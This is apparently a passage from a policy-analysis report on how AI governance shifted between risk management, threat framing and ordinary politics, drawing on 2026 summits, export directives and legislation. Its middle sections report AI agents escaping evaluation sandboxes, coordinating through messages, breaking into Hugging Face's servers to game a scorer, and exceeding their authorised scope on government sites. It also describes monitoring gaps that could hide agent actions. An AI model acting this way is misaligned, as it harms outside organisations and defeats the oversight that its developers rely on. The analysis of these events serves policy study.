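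International AI summits first focused on risk and then moved towards ordinary politics. *Position* (2026), a paper on verifying safety claims, traces their themes from "Safety" at Bletchley in 2023 to "Action" in Paris in 2025 and "Impact" in Delhi in 2026. It argues that each change had its own cause but that together they moved attention away from checking for catastrophic risks before release. Britain and the United States declined to sign the Paris statement. Governments were giving growth and access to technology more weight against safety, as they do with most industries, rather than treating AI as an emergency.

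The logic of threat is strongest in trade and defence policy. Officials name a rival, treat its progress as a danger and restrict what it can obtain. But they mostly do this through standing laws and have been willing to bargain, so even here their measures are less extreme than their description of the threat.

AI governance has therefore mostly followed the logic of risk in companies and in laws on frontier models, but much less in trade and defence. Outside trade and defence, the main alternative to riskification has been politicization. Researchers who look only for the language of threat or risk can miss politicization, because a government that quietly lowers its safety requirements to attract investment uses neither.

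### Why the pattern looks like this

Measured by the number of documents, riskification probably dominates AI governance. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* describes how risk mitigation spread through the EU AI Act, rules for American federal agencies and a unanimous resolution of the UN General Assembly. But documents differ greatly in their effects. A UN resolution on trustworthy AI is not binding, while a single export rule can determine whether a Chinese laboratory gets the chips it needs for its next model.

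Another explanation is that different institutions follow different logics. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells favour this explanation because they found risk language in executive departments and threat language in security bodies. The national security exemptions in European and Californian law also support it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells considered whether the president's politics mattered too, since most of the threat-based documents came from Trump's first term, but they had too few documents to decide. One of Trump's orders, from 2020, mostly used risk language.

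The events of October 2023 suggest that politics was not the main cause. The Biden administration tightened the chip controls on China in the middle of that month, and less than two weeks later Biden signed the order that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use as their model of risk language. Both policies relied on the Commerce Department, where one bureau controls exports and another agency develops standards for testing AI. The same president and department used both logics at once, so the choice between them seems to depend on the task, with officials describing a threat when their job is to hold back a rival and a risk when it is to make products safer.

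The third possibility is that threat language makes risk management acceptable, as Methmann and Rothe argued about the climate. There is some evidence for this. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) notes that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. She then used the warning to argue for routine institutions, proposing common safeguards and a panel of experts.

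The timing also fits for rules on frontier AI, since Anthropic's first safety framework and the Bletchley summit both came within six months of the extinction statement. But the releases of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023 could have prompted the statement, the framework and the summit. Threat language was clearly not necessary for AI risk management in general, because the Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and the American standards agency published a framework for managing AI risks four months before the statement.

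Threat language can also work against risk management, as Khlaaf and Myers West warned about military AI, or its audience may reject it. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, Trump repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", yet he endorsed a voluntary accord in which companies agreed to work with independent auditors. He evidently did not need to believe in an existential threat to support some risk management, although a voluntary accord requires little of companies.

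The division by task explains the most evidence, including the contrasts within a single government. Threat language may still have helped to win support for the first measures aimed specifically at frontier models. Texts alone cannot settle whether it did, because they rarely record what persuaded the people who approved them. Interviews with officials in Washington and London, like those Lingevičius conducted in Brussels, could settle it if the officials were willing to explain whether talk of extinction changed their minds.

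## What happened to risk management when AI systems caused incidents in 2026?

Policy texts show how companies and officials describe AI when nothing has gone badly wrong. An emergency is a harder test because securitization theory predicts that normal rules will then give way. Such a test came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's computers without any human telling them to.

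### The Hugging Face breach

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack software. It ran them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. But the agents left one another messages on an internal OpenAI service, reached the internet, and from 11 July broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data.

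According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert three days later, and on 20 July the company traced the attack to its own agents.

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to examine what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway. OpenAI found other agents that refused.

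The agents do not seem to have been trying to harm Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks, so they looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them. They could already work out the answers, but they assumed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not make that check, so the attack did not raise the agents' scores.

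OpenAI explained the breach mostly through conditions of possibility. The agents' training had rewarded some forms of cheating, and they rarely gave up on hopeless tasks. The company monitored the written reasoning of many models in training, but not in these tests. It later calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It also repeated the test with the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT, and found that they could reduce the agents' tendency to attack the surrounding systems more than a hundredfold.

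Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. When heavy agent activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders who handled it did not know how significant those messages were, and OpenAI repaired the service and restarted the tests.

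The breach exposed a weakness in safety frameworks. These frameworks depend on capability evaluations, and here the evaluation itself harmed an outside company. OpenAI had also never intended to release the model mainly responsible, so a decision about whether it was safe for customers would have come too late or not at all.

The outside investigation supports the main facts, but it had limits. OpenAI set the period that the researchers could study and could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on AI to read the enormous transcripts, although they thought it was often unreliable. They did not check OpenAI's own report. They worried that a harsh account might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and acknowledged that this concern affected some decisions about drafting and redactions, but they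 stood by their conclusions.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* noted that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed cases in which their models reached real organisations during evaluations. Another case involved an Australian government portal. OpenAI disclosed that a configuration mistake at Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, gave models access to the public internet. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department during tests between May and August.

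These incidents varied greatly in severity. OpenAI's agents went beyond their instructions on two American government websites but apparently obtained only public information, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the Hugging Face incident was still the most severe the company had seen. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

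### How the companies paused

Before OpenAI traced the breach, it had already paused internal access to a model because of its behaviour on long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published by OpenAI on 20 July, describes new kinds of failure in the model that the company's usual tests had not caught. OpenAI used these failures to design better tests.

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident was much broader. It first stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet tools on its research computers, then let each kind of work resume once it was secure enough. It also quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible for the attack. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, which is training based on rewards, for models it planned to release. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August while it looked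 for more evidence that its models would behave as intended.

These measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reported that OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*, the models now had to practise on stored copies of web pages.

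Before restarting, OpenAI asked teams of AI agents to attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their sandboxes and reach the internet. OpenAI said it had repaired these flaws and had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This claim is modest, since a more capable model might manage a difficult route.

No outside group had confirmed that every repair worked, either. On 22 October, METR and Redwood described other weaknesses found in an earlier review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

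*The Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Shelving the model went further than OpenAI's handling of the original Astra, which it delayed for less than a month after first suspecting that it had reached the Critical threshold.

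Anthropic was slower to accept the need for a pause. In mid-August it said that its most capable models did not require one if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 31 August it announced that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic had stopped particular activities, but they also show how much depended on each company's own judgement.

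The table compares OpenAI's pauses with the US government's suspension of two Anthropic models in June.

| Suspension | Who decided | Authority | Duration | Condition of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | US government | Export control directive | About 18 days for Fable 5 | Unclear, since the letter gave no specific details of the concern |
| Training of models for release, summer | OpenAI | Its own decision | Two weeks | Stronger security and wider monitoring |
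| Largest planned training run | OpenAI | Its own decision | Until 28 August | More evidence that models behaved as intended |
| Training and evaluation of the most capable models, September | OpenAI | Its own decision | 11 days | Additional safeguards, then training without live internet |

### Why Washington suspended Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's foreign employees. To make sure it complied, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced Anthropic's statement on his blog.

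The government cited its national security authorities. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and had to act abruptly. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for businesses from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and says AI companies may now need internal controls to check their users' nationality.

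This suspension came closer to an exceptional measure than any other that year. The government acted suddenly, gave the company no detailed reasons, and chose whom to exclude by nationality rather than conduct. A developer following its own safety framework would normally identify a dangerous capability and say which safeguards would allow the model to return.

The case for calling the order exceptional is still incomplete. The government used existing export control powers, and access to Fable 5 returned after about 18 days. As with the chip controls, the usual checks on those powers were already weak. The order may therefore be better described as a broad use of routine legal powers than as a breach of the rules.

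The order also complicates the claim that incidents lead to emergency powers. The US government acted most forcefully before the summer's main incident. It does not appear to have issued a comparable order against OpenAI after the company's agents attacked a real business.

### What governments did after the breach

In September, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both called for a slower pace. Later that month, President Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", and that people who wanted to stop its progress did so because it was ahead of China. He responded to a warning about AI by invoking a rival state, and so used security language to argue against restraint.

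The administration preferred voluntary promises. In late September, leading AI companies signed the White House accord, which was not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". An executive order of 2 June had already asked agencies to create a voluntary system through which developers could give the government early access to new models for up to 30 days. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

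A regulator did use some of its ordinary powers. On 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating the AI industry. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The incident therefore cannot have prompted the investigation, though it may have given investigators more to examine.

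On 4 October, Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the group would consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. Clayton has cited financial regulators' risk management as a model, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

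Clayton took a firmer line on responsibility than the president's remarks might suggest, saying in October that a developer is responsible if its AI product hacks a website. He said that after the visa incident, officials told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems. The group is also considering whether companies should have a legal duty to report such incidents, but its recommendations are not due until early February 2027. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that it had no durable strategy backed by Congress.

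Members of Congress proposed stronger powers but did not enact them. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had passed committees, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of the bills would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and accept outside audits.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach. Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down an AI system after a serious incident, and a company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The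 breach began in a structured test of an unreleased model, so the bill would probably not have applied to it.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a different bill on 10 November that would require developers to give the US National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. The agency would normally have 30 days to test them for dangerous capabilities, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations. If the agency missed the deadline, developers could release the model anyway, so a slow review would not turn into a ban. The bill would give a security agency a routine risk-management task.

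Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, finds support in both parties for mandatory rules on frontier models, but expects divided government to make their timing uncertain. By early December, neither the Kill Switch Act nor the testing bill had become law.

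In *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI itself asked California to extend SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. The breach had exposed a gap that this requirement would address more directly than the Kill Switch Act would.

Diplomats chose communication over restrictions. Trump and President Xi Jinping of China agreed in September to share information about AI dangers, and the American government announced a channel for AI incidents. Such a channel could stop one country from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack by the other, but it would do less to prevent the agent from escaping.

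### Were the pauses exceptional measures?

AI companies arguably began to securitize AI in 2026. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" for itself and the world. One of the outside investigators wrote in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence that it "might be the last one we get". Employees called for restraint in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Eleven days later, he and Altman briefed the United Nations Security Council about the dangers.

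The choice of audience matters because macrosecuritization usually lacks an audience with the power to act for humanity. The Security Council comes closer than most because it can impose obligations on every member state. The companies had also interrupted valuable work at great cost. OpenAI said its response needed to go beyond its existing safety framework, which suggests that the normal programme had failed and its leaders were improvising.

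No rule required OpenAI to keep training its models, so it broke none by pausing. This is a problem for the reading that the pauses were exceptional because they were sudden, temporary and outside the usual procedure. If every costly interruption counted as exceptional, closing a factory for a week to repair a dangerous machine would count as emergency politics.

The speeches are better evidence of securitization than the pauses are, but the speakers asked for fairly routine institutions. Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. None of these requires emergency powers, although a global agreement to limit progress could eventually involve them. As in climate politics, the grave warning was an argument for more risk management.

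The speeches also failed to persuade the governments that could have taken exceptional action, so the speakers made at most a securitizing move. Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Security Council does not appear to have adopted binding measures.

The other reading, in which the companies adjusted their risk programmes, explains more of what they did. OpenAI investigated the conditions behind the breach and changed several of them. It now requires monitoring for all training and evaluation in which its more capable models use tools. Staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also began separating its systems so that a single breach should not be enough to reach the internet. This extra protection works as a safety margin, though the company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing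 cost of the work it covers.

The September pause is further evidence of a lasting programme. After a new escape, OpenAI stopped the work, tested its defences and changed the training conditions before resuming. It also said it expected to pause again. Pauses were becoming a tool of risk management, much as an airline grounds an aircraft when an inspection finds a crack.

But an aviation regulator can ground an aircraft against the airline's wishes and decide when it may fly again, whereas OpenAI itself decided when to stop, what counted as a sufficient repair and when to restart. Its summer pause in training models for release lasted two weeks, and another escape followed in September. This does not prove that OpenAI restarted too early, since further testing might have found nothing useful, but outsiders had no power to make it wait. The incident was still handled as a risk to be managed,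 but in a way that gave the public little protection against a company's mistaken judgement.

Government inaction is also weak evidence that states followed the logic of risk. A government committed to precaution could have required monitoring, reporting and independent checks after the breach without declaring an emergency. The US government instead chose voluntary promises and kept weighing safety against growth and its lead over China. Much of its response was therefore politicization, apart from the Fable 5 order and the security bodies' growing role.

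The incidents give some support to Corry's view that risk and threat differ in kind. If risk and threat lay on a single scale, a serious breach should have pushed policy at least some way towards emergency powers. Companies used more alarming language, but their measures remained mostly precautionary, and the government issued its harshest order over a separate concern about foreign access. This support is limited because the breach killed nobody and exposed relatively little private data. If an attack had shut down hospitals, officials would have had a much stronger reason to seize control of a model, and the public would have been more willing to let them.

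## What does governing AI as a risk allow, and what does it rule out?

How officials describe a danger affects which policies they can justify. A government that seized a model after an attack on hospitals could easily defend the seizure as an emergency measure, but would struggle to defend it as risk management. A yearly safety test suits risk management but would look inadequate in an emergency.

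A logic of governance can rule out a policy in principle or only make it hard to win support for. Riskification means accepting some residual risk, so nobody can consistently use it to demand that a danger fall to zero. A compulsory licence for every powerful model fits riskification in principle, but companies will resist it and legislators may not think the risk grave enough to overrule them. Securitization rules out far less in principle, because a speaker who invokes survival claims the right to use any means necessary. But it makes policies that depend on openness or on cooperation with a rival harder to adopt.

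### Eight policies compared

The table applies this distinction to eight policies. Superintelligence here means AI that would far outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks.

| Policy | As risk management | As defence against a threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Testing and disclosure** | Easy to justify | Testing is easy to justify, publishing the results is hard |
| **Outside audit** | Easy | Hard, unless the auditors have security clearance |
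| **Licensing** | Easy in principle, politically harder | Easy, but permission may depend on who the user is |
| **Conditional pause** | Easy in principle, harder if competitors continue | Easy if AI is the threat, hard if a rival state is |
| **Permanent ban on superintelligence** | Ruled out if no evidence could ever lift it | Easy if superintelligence is the threat, hard if a rival state is |
| **State control of laboratories** | Hard | Easy |
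| **Secrecy** | Easy only for dangerous details | Easy |
| **Inspection between rival states** | Easy in principle, hard without trust | Hard if the rival is the threat |

Testing is useful whether AI is governed as a risk or as a security threat, since militaries also want to know what a weapon can do. The two approaches differ over who should see the results. Governing AI as a risk favors publishing them, so that other developers and the public can help correct the conditions that the tests expose. It also favors outside audits, which can catch a company that has assessed itself too leniently. Officials who fear an enemy have reason to keep the results secret.

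Regulators license medicines and aircraft without calling either an existential threat, and they could license AI models in the same way. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a US government directive of June 2026 instead required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. A medicines regulator assesses whether a product is safe, but this rule depended on the user's nationality. That makes sense if the danger is a foreign adversary, but it does not stop an American criminal from exploiting any weakness that a foreign adversary could.

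The directive also shows how secrecy can obstruct risk management. Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*, reports that the government gave Anthropic only a spoken account of one way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic described it as asking the model to read some code and repair the flaws. The company said other public models could do the same, and that withdrawing every model with such a weakness would halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, but if officials will not fully explain a weakness, a developer cannot repair it and outsiders cannot judge whether a repair has worked. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

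Risk management allows some secrecy. A developer can reasonably hide a software flaw until engineers have repaired it, and should never publish instructions for making a dangerous virus. Keeping the reasons for a rule secret is much harder to justify, because then no one can check whether the rule addresses the right conditions.

A government could take control of frontier AI without formally nationalizing any company. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes how a state project could monopolise the computing power needed for frontier training, which would in effect ban it elsewhere. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.) Supporters of such projects often cite rivalry with other countries. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that in 2024 a commission advising Congress on China recommended a programme modelled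 on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI faster. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) predicts that a successful national project would absorb friendly developers and block adversaries.

Risk-based arguments can also support state control. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* cites RAND's finding that, without state help, companies may be unable to stop well-resourced governments from stealing model weights. But this is a better argument for government protection than for government ownership. The paper also warns that a careless or insecure central project could damage national security more than the present arrangement does.

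Inspection between rivals is difficult under either logic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that extreme shared dangers have led rival powers to cooperate on arms control, but that a state may refuse to limit its own AI if it cannot check what others are doing. Distrust makes a government want to inspect its rival's data centres, but also makes it reluctant to let the rival inspect its own. Some features of the technology may make inspection more feasible. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) stresses that frontier training is costly, physically detectable and concentrated in few places. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that inspectors who visit data centres can often make up for monitoring technology that does not yet exist.

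When AI is governed as a risk, a pause with stated conditions for restarting is an ordinary precaution, as OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were. Under securitization, support for a pause depends on what is seen as the threat. Stopping is a defence if the threat is AI itself, but looks like surrender if the threat is China. President Trump made roughly the latter argument in response to calls for a slower pace.

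Riskification ties a measure to the conditions that make harm possible, so it cannot support a ban that would stay in force even if those conditions disappeared. A legislature could still permanently ban superintelligence on moral grounds, much as the European Union banned social scoring, but the ban would not be a form of risk management.

### The case for risk management

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend managing AI's risks instead of identifying threats, because they think this leads to more sustainable and cooperative policies. Officials who admit that their estimates may be wrong can tighten or relax a rule as the evidence improves, without first declaring an emergency over. They also don't need to name an enemy, so a Chinese laboratory can test its models for biological weapons risks in the same way as an American one, and a company can adopt safeguards without accepting that it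 is an enemy. Rival governments could sign the Bletchley Declaration partly because it didn't blame any of them.

Rights are also safer when normal law stays in force. A European regulator must give reasons for its decisions, and a company can challenge them in court. The June directive, by contrast, shut out Anthropic's own foreign employees because of their nationality, regardless of what they had done. Risk policies can also be intrusive, for example for homeowners on a flood plain, but the people affected can still contest them in the usual ways.

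Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would eventually like governments to handle AI's dangers through ordinary policymaking. They think this will require trust between countries, open and standardised risk management, and rules that keep up with the technology. But ordinary politics allows governments to put growth ahead of safety, so a government that made this change too early might give up its safety margins before anyone had shown they were unnecessary.

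The evidence for the recommendation is also indirect. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied the language of 25 American texts but did not compare how well different policies worked, so their recommendation rests mainly on securitization theory and the history of other dangers.

They also see a limit to what governments can do without securitization. In their view, a duty to report training runs and test results fits normal politics, but having a government or international agency register, monitor and control every AI system above a certain capability "would likely require a prior securitization of AI".

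Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells are probably right about control, but registration seems easier. The European Union already requires providers to register high-risk systems, and China requires the registration of certain AI services. Neither relies on emergency powers to do so. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use medicines and aviation as examples of normal politics, yet regulators in those industries decide whether a company may sell a drug or fly a new aircraft. Compulsory registration and even licensing are therefore compatible with riskification in principle. The obstacle is political, especially in the United States, where the executive order of June 2026 expressly avoided compulsory licensing. American legislators might accept such a system only if they feared a national catastrophe.

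### The case against risk management

AI companies manage risk on the assumption that development will continue. Their safety frameworks set out which safeguards the next model needs, but seldom address whether anyone should build it. Governments could change this practice. Planners who manage flood risk sometimes forbid all building on the lowest land, and a government could likewise decide that some models are too dangerous to train.

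A more basic problem is that governing AI as a risk means accepting some residual risk. If a government tolerated a one-in-1,000 chance of human extinction each year, and the risk stayed exactly at that limit, the chance of extinction over a century would be about 9.5%. Unlike a factory accident, extinction would leave nobody to compensate or to learn from the mistake. With a yearly limit of one in a million, the chance over a century would fall to about one in 10,000. The objection is much weaker against a limit that strict, but no frontier developer can currently show that it meets one.

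Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that risk management could also act too late. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop a dangerous capability, so a developer might discover one only after training. If the trained model could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control both its use and any further training, which would take more invasive measures. Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop development before such a model exists.

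A defender of riskification could answer that if tests might reveal a danger too late, a cautious government can use a safety margin and stop training well below the level that worries it. This answers the objection in principle, but few companies or governments have adopted margins that wide. A sufficient margin may also amount to a ban when nobody knows where the danger begins.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that managing risks indefinitely can also spread a vague sense of insecurity, make danger seem normal and encourage people to police themselves. An engineer who signs a report on catastrophic risk every few months may stop taking that risk seriously.

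### Does the case for a ban need an enemy?

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, organised the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that development will be safe and controllable, and until it has "strong public buy-in". It has gathered more than 71,000 signatures. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, among the signatories.

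The statement names no enemy in the usual sense. Its introduction mentions companies that aim to build superintelligence in the coming decade, along with dangers ranging from unemployment to extinction. The institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, criticises technology companies for proceeding without guardrails, oversight or broad public consent. Neither text blames a rival country or asks for emergency powers. The harm is possible rather than imminent, and the prohibition would end if certain conditions were met.

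The requirement of scientific consensus is typical of riskification, because it makes the ban depend on the state of knowledge. The requirement of public support belongs more to politicization, because the public could decide that superintelligence was not worth it even if scientists agreed that the remaining risk was tiny. The statement does not specify how to measure public support or how many scientists make a consensus, so the conditional ban could become permanent in practice.

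Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, uses much stronger security language. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a June 2026 commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, he compares superintelligence to nuclear war. Browne argues that a nuclear weapon is only an instrument, while a superintelligent system could copy and improve itself and resist being shut down. He therefore calls such systems "threat actors in and of themselves". He wants Britain to prohibit their development at home and then build a coalition for a global ban.

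Browne describes superintelligence, which nobody has built, as an enemy. He also claims that scientists know no way to control it, that losing control could be irreversible, and that no state would benefit. If all three claims are true, they would justify a ban even if superintelligence had no hostile aims, just as engineers would close a dam they could not make safe.

Browne's best historical example is a risk assessment. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. Browne argues that leading AI scientists, by contrast, have not found the risk from superintelligence to be negligible. This argument is about whether a danger is tolerable, and it does not require an emergency. Britain could pass the domestic ban he wants as an ordinary law.

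Browne's claim that no state would benefit is the weakest, because a government might expect to control superintelligence or fear that a rival will build it first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to examine the assumption that a pause would be against a state's own interest. It reports that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, had illustrated this assumption with an announcement by Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, of plans for superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

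An invented example shows how much depends on the danger and on trust. Suppose two equally capable states could build superintelligence. A state gains 100 if it builds first and keeps control, and loses 100 if its rival does. If either loses control, both lose 1,000. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the first system matters. The table gives the average result for one state.

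| Chance of losing control | Neither builds | Only this state builds | Both build | Only the rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 0 | 45 | −50 | −145 |
| **10%** | 0 | −10 | −100 | −190 |

If the chance of losing control is 5%, a state does better by building even if its rival has stopped, but at 10% it does better by stopping, provided that the rival stops too. If the rival builds, the state still prefers to build at 10%, because building yields −100 and stopping yields −190. So a ban can serve both states' interests without either regarding the other as an enemy, but each needs reliable evidence that the other has stopped. The ban also depends on both governments believing that the danger is large, since a government that put the chance of losing control at 1% would expect to gain by breaking the agreement.

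*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) makes the more practical objection that prohibition seldom stops a technology from spreading and may drive development underground or abroad. This is a good reason to doubt that a ban in one country would be enough, and the main reason supporters of a ban want international inspection.

### The dangers of securitization

Security language may not help a ban, even if it makes leaders take the danger seriously. Nathan Sears, who proposed in 2020 that security policy should protect humanity as a whole, later studied why states rarely act on that principle. The abstract of his 2023 dissertation, reproduced in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, describes a contest between protecting humanity and protecting the nation. Sears examined efforts to control atomic energy in the 1940s, the negotiations over the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since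 2014. He concluded that action on behalf of humanity fails when states fear a rival more than the shared danger.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells report that Sears considered this the main reason for past failures. They apply his finding to AI with an extreme example, in which one country comes close to building a transformative system and another bombs its data centres to keep it from gaining a permanent advantage. Both countries would be less safe as a result of acting in the name of national survival.

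Sears's conclusion rests on a few cases, and the AI case was still unfolding. National security measures can also protect outsiders. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that the United States ended its biological weapons programme to make its adversaries less likely to acquire such weapons, and that this lowered the danger for everyone. A country that makes its developers guard their model weights against Chinese spies also makes it harder for terrorists to steal them. Securitization is therefore most dangerous when officials believe beating a rival matters more than reducing a danger both sides face.

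Treating humanity as the referent object, the thing to be protected, would avoid some of this rivalry, and Sears thought this better than focusing on national security. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, similarly argues that states that neglect humanity's survival in nuclear policy also undermine their own survival. But there is no world government to act for humanity, so powerful states would probably decide what its safety required.

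In *Existential security: Safeguarding humanity or globalising power?*, a reply to Sears's 2020 proposal, Hobson and Corry (2023) warn that a "global security elite" could extend existing international hierarchies while claiming to protect everyone. With advanced AI, for example, a few governments could declare the technology too dangerous for everyone else and keep it for themselves. Hobson and Corry add that the word "humanity" can hide differences in who causes a danger and who suffers from it.

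Hobson and Corry also worry about what happens when officials combine security with risk. An emergency response to a direct threat has a particular target, but conditions that could someday lead to catastrophe exist almost everywhere, so emergency powers against them have no obvious limit. Their example is a 2019 paper in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered global surveillance as a defence against destructive technologies. They accept that combining the two might improve preparation for distant dangers, but fear it could also produce far more securitization than anyone originally wanted.

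### A precautionary ban as a test

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues shows in detail how riskification and securitization might work together. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs that use more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. It would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times the maximum the agreement would allow.

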